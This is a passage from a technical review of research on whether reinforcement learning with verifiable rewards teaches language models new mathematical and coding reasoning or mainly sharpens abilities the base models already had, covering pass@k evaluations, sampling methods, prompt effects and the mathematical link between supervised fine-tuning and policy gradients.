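There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times. They reported results under three rules: a solution was accepted if the judge approved it at least once, most of the time, or every time.

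Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, an RL-trained model that Yue and colleagues had tested. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training cutoff, so the base model couldn't have memorised the answers. The abstract of a 2025 draft reports gains "for all values of K" without restricting the claim to AIME, but the other tests gave different results. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, because the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. RL brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to DAPO's training data, which consisted entirely of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

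The hand checks by Yue and colleagues are only weak evidence that the base model wasn't guessing on competition problems. Both models had sound solutions to nearly all the hard GSM8K problems, but those are school word problems, where guessing may be less common. On hard AIME 2024 problems, the base model had a valid derivation for 5 of 6 and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, but six problems are very few. Even if the base model had purely guessed on a third of the problems it solved, a sample of six would include at least five with sound solutions 35% of the time.

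The judge also makes mistakes, and they don't affect both models equally. Suppose it wrongly rejects 20% of sound solutions. An RL-trained model with 200 sound solutions to a problem still gets credit for solving it, but a base model with only one is denied credit a fifth of the time. Accepting a solution after a single approval reduces this bias but lets more flawed reasoning through. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean the model learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge can't find errors.

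Their results on code don't require a judge because lucky guesses are rare there. AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the distilled model it started from on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Skywork-OR1, which started from the same distilled model, also stayed ahead of it on the newest version, and at large $k$ its whole lead came from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for other coding models. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, so the training recipe or the starting model must also matter.

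Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the chance that the model's reasoning is correct. Correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, and incorrect reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

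where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +1.46 and incorrect reasoning gets −0.36. Training then favours correct reasoning even though the checker never looks at it. This fails when a flawed method gives the right answer as often as a sound one does.

It also stops working once every answer to a problem is right, because answers that all get the same reward give no training signal. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 400 steps the model answered most of the fully learned training problems correctly every time. For the median problem, the judge still found flaws in about 30% of those correct answers.

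Wen and colleagues also tested the solutions without relying on the judge, by fine-tuning the base model on solutions from different stages of the RL run. Later solutions produced better models, and training on solutions from the final RL model raised the base model's pass@1 close to that of the RL model itself. Even solutions in which the judge had found errors became better training data as RL went on. This suggests that RL improved the reasoning in ways the judge's verdicts don't fully reflect.

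### Saturated problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that RL lowers pass@k at large $k$, but deny that this shows RL taught the model nothing new. A problem with success rate $p$ contributes $1-(1-p)^k$ to the score, and raising $p$ slightly improves that at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

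If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 1/8$ per sample, its pass@256 falls short of 1 by only about $10^{-15}$. Raising the success rate from 1/8 to 1 makes the model far more useful but can't noticeably raise its pass@256. The same updates can make the model's answers less varied and stop it from solving some problems that it solved only rarely, so most of the training can lower the score but can hardly raise it.

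Chen and colleagues' argument is weakest where it infers a problem's true success rate from the attempts sampled in training. They say that any problem likely enough to yield a success in eight attempts has a pass@256 indistinguishable from 1, but this isn't true of problems the model rarely solves, even if one of the eight attempts happens to succeed.

| True success rate | Groups of eight with at least one success | pass@256 |
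|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 66% | above 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | above 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% |

How much this matters depends on the training problems. Suppose 95% of them have a success rate of 0.1% and the rest have a rate of 10%. Then 28% of the groups with exactly one success come from the very hard problems, where pass@256 can still improve a lot. For a mathematics model trained on ordinary competition problems, the share would be much smaller and the approximation would be good. But the exceptions are the cases where RL could make a rare solution common.

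Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through the roughly 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. The table gives percentage scores averaged over two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7 | 70.6 |

The last 15 epochs raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. By the end, the model was solving 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%. But pass@256 had already fallen 4.5 points in the first five epochs, while pass@1 was still rising fast, so stopping early would have avoided only about half the drop in pass@256.

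In a more direct test, each run trained only on groups with a particular number of successes. The run that used only groups with no successes ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on the harder tests. Runs that used groups with more successes tended to lose coverage, and the losses grew with the number of successes.

This fits the saturation argument, but there is another explanation. The algorithm in this experiment gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, so unlike GRPO, it learns from a group of eight wrong answers. The run trained only on such groups, so it never reinforced a correct answer, and it may have raised coverage simply by spreading probability away from common mistakes. Training on groups with more successes also reinforces more and penalises less, so the experiment doesn't show whether the losses come from training on saturated problems or from reinforcing correct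 answers. Groups with no successes can also come from problems the model is able to solve. If a problem's pass@256 is 99%, a group of eight attempts will still contain no success 87% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also looked for new abilities hidden by the overall decline. Before training, the model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems from three held-out tests. After 20 epochs of ordinary RL, it solved 38 of these but no longer solved 152 of the 711 it had solved before. Many of these changes could be chance. If training had changed nothing, a problem with five successes across the two evaluations would have all five in the later one only 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before it, so the evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains.

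These losses aren't inevitable. Chen and colleagues designed a method that gives the most weight to groups with no successes, less to groups with one to three successes, and none to the rest. It also gives less weight to correct answers than to wrong ones. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Base model, pass@1 | New method, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
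| MATH500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

The AIME 2025 gain at 256 attempts is only three problems out of 30, and each method had a single training run. Still, on the three larger tests the method kept most of the usual gain in pass@1 without lowering pass@256. A crossing in the pass@k curves can therefore come from how a particular training recipe distributes its updates rather than from a limit on RL in general.

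### Token budgets

An answer that runs past the token budget counts as wrong, so a model can raise its score just by finishing sooner. *What Outcome RL Buys* estimates how much of RL's gain comes from this. It compares 20 released RL-trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from, using eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem. It then divides the change in pass@1 into three parts:

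- Finishing is the part that comes from completing more, or fewer, answers within the budget.
- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once an answer is finished.
- Reach is the RL-trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the RL-trained model did the same.

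Outside the problems that count towards reach, accuracy is the share of answers finished, $f$, times the share of finished answers that are right, $a$. The change splits exactly:

$$\Delta(fa) = \Delta f \cdot a_{\text{RL}} + f_{\text{start}} \cdot \Delta a$$

The first term is the gain from finishing more answers, and the second is the gain from reliability. Suppose the starting model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, and RL raises these figures to 80% and 65%. Overall accuracy rises from 30% to 52%. Finishing accounts for 19.5 of the 22 percentage points and reliability for 2.5.

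At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from changes in how often models finished their answers. This includes losses as well as gains, since some models had learned to write longer answers that no longer fit the budget. Most of the gains didn't reflect new knowledge. On problems where RL had helped a model finish within 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.44 at that budget and the RL-trained models scored 0.68, but the starting models scored 0.80 when given 64,000 tokens.

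With larger budgets, most of the gain came from reliability. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the budget used for RL. In those cases, greater reliability added an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more answers added an average of only 0.2.

Reach was at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. The paper also examines 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, and five of these apparently new solutions (3.5%) held up under closer checks. For 121 of the problems, the budget was 16,000 tokens. The starting models solved 87 of these with 56 more attempts. Another 22 results didn't hold up when both models answered again, and nine were due to the form of the answer, which left three. The other two came from the remaining 23 problems, which were tested at the budgets used for RL.

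Testing with only eight attempts makes it easier for a problem to look newly solved, which makes the small reach more striking. Other parts of the definition lower the figure. A problem counts only if the starting model finished all eight attempts, and losses are subtracted, so a model that gains ten problems and loses ten has a reach of about zero. If problems with some unfinished attempts also counted as unsolved, the reach of ProRL v2, a later version of the ProRL model, would be 6.7 points. No other model's reach would rise above two points.

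All 20 of the study's starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning, a skill many had learned by distillation, so RL might still add more to a true base model.

A tight token budget usually favours the RL-trained model if RL has taught it to be brief, while lucky guesses help the base model at large $k$. A larger budget would therefore make some claims that RL adds abilities look weaker, and it wouldn't remove the crossings that Yang found in tests with a generous budget.

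### Prompt templates

A prompt can also hide an ability the model already has. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. Their training prompt contained an empty reasoning section, which makes the model skip the long reasoning. They ran GRPO for 100 steps with this prompt and tested the model before and after RL, using both the training prompt and the model's native thinking format.

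The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, as percentages, on 250 of the harder MATH problems. The last two columns cover 50 problems that the model did not solve in its first 64 attempts before RL. The first of these columns gives the percentage of problems for which 192 further attempts produced at least one right answer. The second gives the percentage for which at least one right answer also had reasoning that a judge model accepted.

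| Model and prompt | pass@1 | pass@256 | Right answer on hard problems | Right answer with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, direct answers | 25.8 | 89.6 | 48 | 16 |
| After RL, direct answers | 62.9 | 92.8 | 64 | 52 |
| Before RL, native thinking | 61.4 | 92.8 | 60 | 50 |
| After RL, native thinking | 68.6 | 93.2 | 66 | 60 |

With the direct-answer prompt, RL seems to have added a lot. The share of hard problems with a valid solution rose from 16% to 52%. But switching the untrained model to its native thinking format raised it to 50% without any RL. (That format also came with a larger token budget, 16,000 instead of 8,000, but the untrained model's direct answers averaged only 762 tokens and never reached the limit.)

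When both models used the native format, the gap in pass@256 was much smaller, at 0.4 points, or one problem out of 250. RL raised the share of hard problems with a valid solution from 50% to 60%, but that is a difference of only five problems and could be chance. In a separate run that used the native format for RL from the start, the share was 52%. RL did make the model better at single attempts, and its answers were shorter and ran out of tokens less often.

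Lin and colleagues also kept only the part of RL's change to the model's parameters that lay along six directions. They had found these directions from the model's own answers before RL, without using any rewards, and moving along the main one makes the model reason for longer. This part of the change alone raised the share of hard problems with a valid solution to 56% with the direct-answer prompt. Most of the apparent new ability therefore came from restoring the longer reasoning that the prompt had suppressed.

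These results help reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of Wen and colleagues. With the direct-answer prompt, the untrained model gave correct answers to 24 of the 50 hard problems but valid reasoning for only eight, so lucky guesses can greatly inflate pass@k, as Wen and colleagues argue. But a large gain in CoT-Pass@K doesn't prove that RL added an ability, because a better prompt can produce nearly the same gain. The early rise in coverage in *Ring-Zero* may have a similar explanation. The rule for finding the final answer also affects scores. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of the model's boxes, the base model's scores rose on every test.

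Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own setting, a single 0.6-billion-parameter model and 100 steps of RL. That model had a thinking mode because its developers had already post-trained it. Wen and colleagues tested a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has no such mode to restore, so their result on AIME may not have the same cause. The nearest equivalent for a base model would be to try several prompts, including some with worked examples. Yue and colleagues used no worked examples, which probably handicapped the base models. Their choice of prompt could therefore explain why an RL-trained model stays ahead, but not why a base model overtakes it.

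## Which parts of a model's answers reinforcement learning changes

Scores such as pass@k show how much RL changed a model, but not where in its answers the change happened. To find out, researchers intervene while a model is writing by swapping single tokens, supplying the opening words, or changing how tokens are sampled. If a base model needs only a little of this help to match its RL-trained version, much of the skill was probably there before RL.

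### Borrowing single tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated each answer using both Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, with no SFT in between. At each position, they computed both models' probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. If the same token was most probable under both models, they sampled the next token from the base model. Otherwise, they used the RL-trained model's most probable token.

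The test was 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Scores are percentages.

| How the answer was written | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same, taking the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Hybrid, taking the RL-trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.44 | 43.33 |
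| RL-trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |

Only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the RL-trained model, yet the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

The high recovery is less surprising given that the hybrid uses the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices differ. If the software always took the first choice instead of sampling, the hybrid would write exactly what the RL-trained model writes. The more informative result is that the first choices differ for only 4% of tokens. In a long answer, that is still about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything written after it. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

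Taking a first choice might also help by avoiding an unlucky draw. The third row of the table tests this by using the base model's own first choice at the same kind of position. That gave 14.74%, below the hybrid's 18.44%, so most of the later benefit comes from which token the RL-trained model picks.

A single token can affect whether an answer is correct, as in one AIME 2025 problem. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 pairs, and (0, 0) belongs to both. The base model failed all 16 attempts, and in two of them it answered 118 because it counted (0, 0) twice. One hybrid answer also reached 118. At that point, the base model's most likely next token started a new section, but the RL-trained model's was "Wait". The base model wrote most of the check for overlap that followed, which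 led to the correct answer of 117.

Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and found that about 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up about 2%. Forcing "Wait" wherever the base model began a new section straight after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. The base model's uncertainty predicts quite accurately where the two models' probabilities will differ most, but choosing the right token there is harder.

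Given 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Mixing the two models' complete answers, with 92% from the RL-trained model, solved only 61.45%. So the useful choices RL taught the model can be separated from at least some of the lost variety, although the hybrid takes more compute because both models have to run at every token.

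This doesn't show that the hybrid can solve problems the base model can't. In the larger run, the base model's coverage doubled from 31% at 16 attempts to 62% at 256, so it could sometimes solve many of the problems it had failed 16 times.

### The opening words

All 1,920 of the hybrid's AIME answers began with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word. Making the base model begin with this word, and changing nothing else, recovered 35% of the gain from RL. The later replacements added another 5.2 points.

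Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found even larger effects from openings of two tokens. For each model, they chose an opening that made its repeated answers agree with each other, without using any correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay". It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while an RL-trained version of the model scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised it from 72% to 87%, about the same as RL.

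On harder problems, the results depended on the model. The opening raised Olmo-3-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12% to 23%, about halfway to the RL-trained model's 35%. It raised Qwen3-14B's score from 10% to 30%, slightly above the 27% of its RL-trained version. That version had trained for only 300 steps on the MATH training set, which is easier than AIME, so it may have learned little beyond a better opening. Differences in training could also explain why a single word recovered only a third of the gain in the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose RL run was longer and used harder problems.

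RL made these openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo-3-7B's from 0.14 to 0.65 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.04 to 0.58. In answers written by the RL-trained models, the base and RL-trained models' predictions differed most over the first two tokens and were similar after that.

An opening like this works because of what the model saw in earlier training. Near the end of pretraining, Olmo-3-7B's data included long worked solutions generated by other models, and 83% of these began with "Okay". To test whether this association was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for this stage and trained the model again on 10 billion tokens. When its answers began with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37% on MATH-500. With the same opening, a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% and tended to invent a problem about chicken nuggets.

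These "base models" had therefore already learned from long outside solutions, much as a distilled model does, and the opening brings out what they learned. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped.

### Sharpening a model without training it

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reasoned that if RL only sharpens a model, moving probability towards answers it could already produce, a better way of sampling from the base model should work as well. They proposed drawing answers from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

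$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 4$, the value they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature does something similar, but it adjusts one token at a time without accounting for how probability is divided among the continuations. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three complete answers with probability 0.2 each. At $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling weights A by $0.4^2$ and B by $0.6^2$, so it picks A 31% of the time. The power distribution weights A by $0.4^2$ and B by $3 \times 0.2^2$, so it picks A 57% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

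Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their sampler writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything from there. It keeps either the old or the new version, with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the power distribution and how likely the rewriting step was to produce each one. After ten rewrites it moves on to the next block. In their experiments this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

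With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, while GRPO reached 78.5%. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so it was enough for most of that improvement. Power sampling did better than GRPO on programming problems, which the GRPO run hadn't trained on. Power sampling also kept pass@k at or above the base model's, without the loss seen after RL.

Their tests did not include AIME. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling on AIME with the same settings but a longer token limit, and found no consistent improvement.

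| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Always the first choice | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of Qwen3-4B's gain from RL. Ordinary sampling in this comparison already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, so sharpening had less to add. On AIME, power sampling also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

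The sampler could be the cause of the failure. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that existing methods don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Karan and Du's sampler accepts almost only rewrites that make the text more likely, so in practice it searches for likely answers. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) reports better results when the rewriting starts at positions where the model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tried a related change on AIME, rewriting only where a classifier predicted a large difference between the base and RL-trained models, and got 9.8%.

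Talwar and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by training a model towards the power distribution. As shown earlier, the best possible policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward for an answer is $\beta(\alpha - 1)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, this becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\alpha$, the power distribution. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling. The training failed on the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, because its answers became far too short. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a sharpened distribution favours shorter answers.

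These results count against a narrow version of the sharpening claim, in which RL only raises the probability of answers that were already likely. Power sampling favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, while RLVR rewards correct answers. The two methods favour the same answers when likely answers are usually correct. On AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base is right only a tenth of the time, so most of the answers it is likely to give are wrong. RL also doubled the length of its answers, while exact sharpening would favour shorter ones.

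The broader claim, that RL makes common the correct answers a base model already gave occasionally, still stands. The Qwen3-4B base model solved as many AIME problems as its RL-trained version when both had 256 attempts.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

RL might reduce the variety of a model's solutions because the model loses the ability to carry out some approaches, or because it keeps the ability but no longer starts them. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these possibilities using Countdown, the number puzzle from the study by Park and colleagues. A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, so the researchers could see which ones a model stopped finding.

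They grouped solutions by their "entrance", which is the first number and the first operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a solution can start with "4 ×" and continue as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The chance of solving a puzzle through a given entrance is then a product:

$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{start with } b) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid \text{start with } b)$$

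Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 new puzzles. The last column of the table gives the average share of a puzzle's possible solutions that the model found in 320 attempts. All scores are percentages.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 41.6 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
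| 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Coverage rose and then fell, but at step 275 it was still higher than the base model's. Much of the early rise probably came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format. Format learning is a less likely explanation for the later fall. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose more than fivefold, but the model stopped solving 33 puzzles it had solved before and solved no new ones. Even on the 58 puzzles it solved at both steps, the share of solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%.

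To see where the change happened, Zhou and Li took 1,530 correct solutions written by a program and measured the probability the model gave each token at training steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the log-probability of tokens before the first operation fell by an average of 4.50, which makes a token about 90 times less likely. For tokens after the first operation, the average fall was only 0.28, a factor of about 1.3. The largest fall was at the first number, which helps determine the entrance. A separate GRPO run showed the same pattern, with falls of 8.08 and 0.71.

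They then supplied the entrance themselves, for example by starting the answer with "Let me try: 4 ×". At step 275, this raised the chance of a correct solution through the chosen entrance from 1.8% to 21.2%. The comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the 1.8% comes from answers that began with neutral text the researchers supplied. With that text and no entrance, the model solved the puzzle by any route only 6% of the time, compared with 28.5% normally.

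Stronger evidence comes from 28 entrances that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these entrances, the model finished correctly 53% of the time at step 275 and 48% at step 50. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the model had become worse at completing solutions it no longer started.

Blending part of the later model's parameters with those from step 50 restored some of the lost variety. It raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no loss in pass@1. Asking the model to try a different method had little effect.

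RL similarly narrows how a model solves ordinary mathematics problems. In one school problem, Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5, and has 110 left. The question is how many he baked last year. The base model Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The SimpleRL-Zoo version, trained with RL, never did so in 64 attempts and set up the same equation in 53 of them. Across six mathematics tests, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% after RL, while pass@64 hardly changed.

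In longer problems, starting well is only part of the difficulty. In Yang's tests, ProRL usually failed on the problems it had lost the ability to solve, even when given a long correct opening. In Countdown, only a few tokens remain after the first operation, so much less can go wrong. RL also doesn't always narrow a model's openings this much. In the training of Olmo-3-7B, where RL came after SFT and preference training, the entropy of the first calculation stayed nearly the same and pass@64 rose.

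### Rewards that don't track correctness

If RL mostly brings out habits that a model already has, it might work even with a bad reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. Some models' mathematics scores rose after training with random rewards, and even with rewards negatively correlated with correctness. The effect was strong in Qwen models, but the same rewards often did little for other model families.

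A random reward can't direct a model towards correct answers because, like a baseline, it doesn't depend on the answer, so its expected contribution to the policy gradient is zero. Any consistent improvement has to come from another part of the algorithm, such as clipping, and from tendencies the model already has. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as promoting behaviours that pretraining had already made likely. This would help a model whose common habits lead to good solutions, but not one without such habits.

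The habit can't always be an opening phrase, because the best openings Wang and colleagues found added only 2 to 3 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Later work suggests that the scores rose because the models had memorised test data. If a model's pretraining data included a public test's problems and answers, RL could raise its score by making it more likely to recall them, whatever the reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains to this kind of memorisation. Gains by Qwen models on older tests such as MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence about reasoning, though much of the literature on both sides of the debate relies on them.

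The AIME results from Zhang and colleagues look less vulnerable to memorisation. They removed AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from the RL training data, and the base model scored slightly lower on those two years (8.9%) than on 2024 and 2025 (11.2%). If it had memorised many of the older answers, it would probably have scored higher on the older problems.

### Learning when to reason

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms the base model already has. The paper identifies directions in a base model's internal activity that correspond to kinds of reasoning. Adding one of these directions to the activity while the model is running, a technique called steering, can bring out the matching behaviour.

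The "Wait" in the AIME example fits this account, since the base model could carry out the check once something had prompted it. The failure of fixed rules fits too, because they put the right words in the wrong places. But most of the replaced tokens had no obvious connection to checking or changing approach. Zhang and colleagues suggest a direct test, which they haven't run, that would keep only the RL-trained model's reflective words and compare them with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

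In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside a model during RL. They used 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, from step 200 to step 2,600 of its RL training, and inserted arithmetic mistakes into its solutions to school word problems. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect the mistakes. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

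For one kind of mistake, adding 3 to a number, the probe's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 versions of the model, with no clear trend. Results for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat. Mistakes were therefore about as easy to detect from the model's activity late in training as early on. Another probe, trained to tell early versions from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changed the model's output but did not change its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes.

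The experiment is small. Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little internal change to find, and the comparison misses anything that happened in the first 200 steps. Coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128. Probes also show only that information is present, so RL could have taught the model to use the same error signal better without these probes detecting it.

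## The derivations that make supervised fine-tuning a form of reinforcement learning

The second claim is that SFT is mathematically a special case of RL. In 2025, researchers made three arguments for it. The first rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient, the second shows that SFT raises a lower bound on expected reward, and the third treats SFT as learning a reward function from examples. The algebra is short and mostly sound, but the arguments need different assumptions and lead to different conclusions.

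### Rewriting the gradient

Wu and colleagues, in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the gradient of the SFT loss and change only how it is written. For one prompt, left out of the notation, with one reference answer $y^*$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} &= -\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*) \\
&= -\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \\
&= -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \\
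&= -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for every other answer. The second line sums over all possible answers, although only the reference answer's term is nonzero. The third multiplies and divides each term by the model's probability for that answer. The sum is now weighted by the model's probabilities, so the fourth line writes it as an average over the model's answers.

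The policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$. The last line has the same form, with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and an extra weight of $1/\pi_\theta$. The minus sign appears because SFT lowers a loss while RL raises a reward. The derivation assumes only that the model gives the reference answer nonzero probability, which softmax guarantees.

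Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weaknesses to the weight $1/\pi_\theta$. It becomes very large when the model gives the reference answer a low probability, which they say makes training unstable and leads to overfitting. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation and a similar diagnosis in *GFT*. They add that the model can learn from only one answer per prompt, since every other answer has a reward of zero.

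### What the weight does for rare answers

Suppose the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.02. If it samples one answer and gets a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is 0.02. SFT maximises the logarithm of this expected reward. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the SFT gradient points in the same direction as the plain policy gradient and is 50 times as large.

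A factor of 50 only changes the size of the step when there is a single prompt, but with many prompts it changes which prompts influence the update most. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient of the reference answer's probability. The GRPO column assumes very large groups, for which dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the update by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Probability of the reference answer | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | SFT |
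|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

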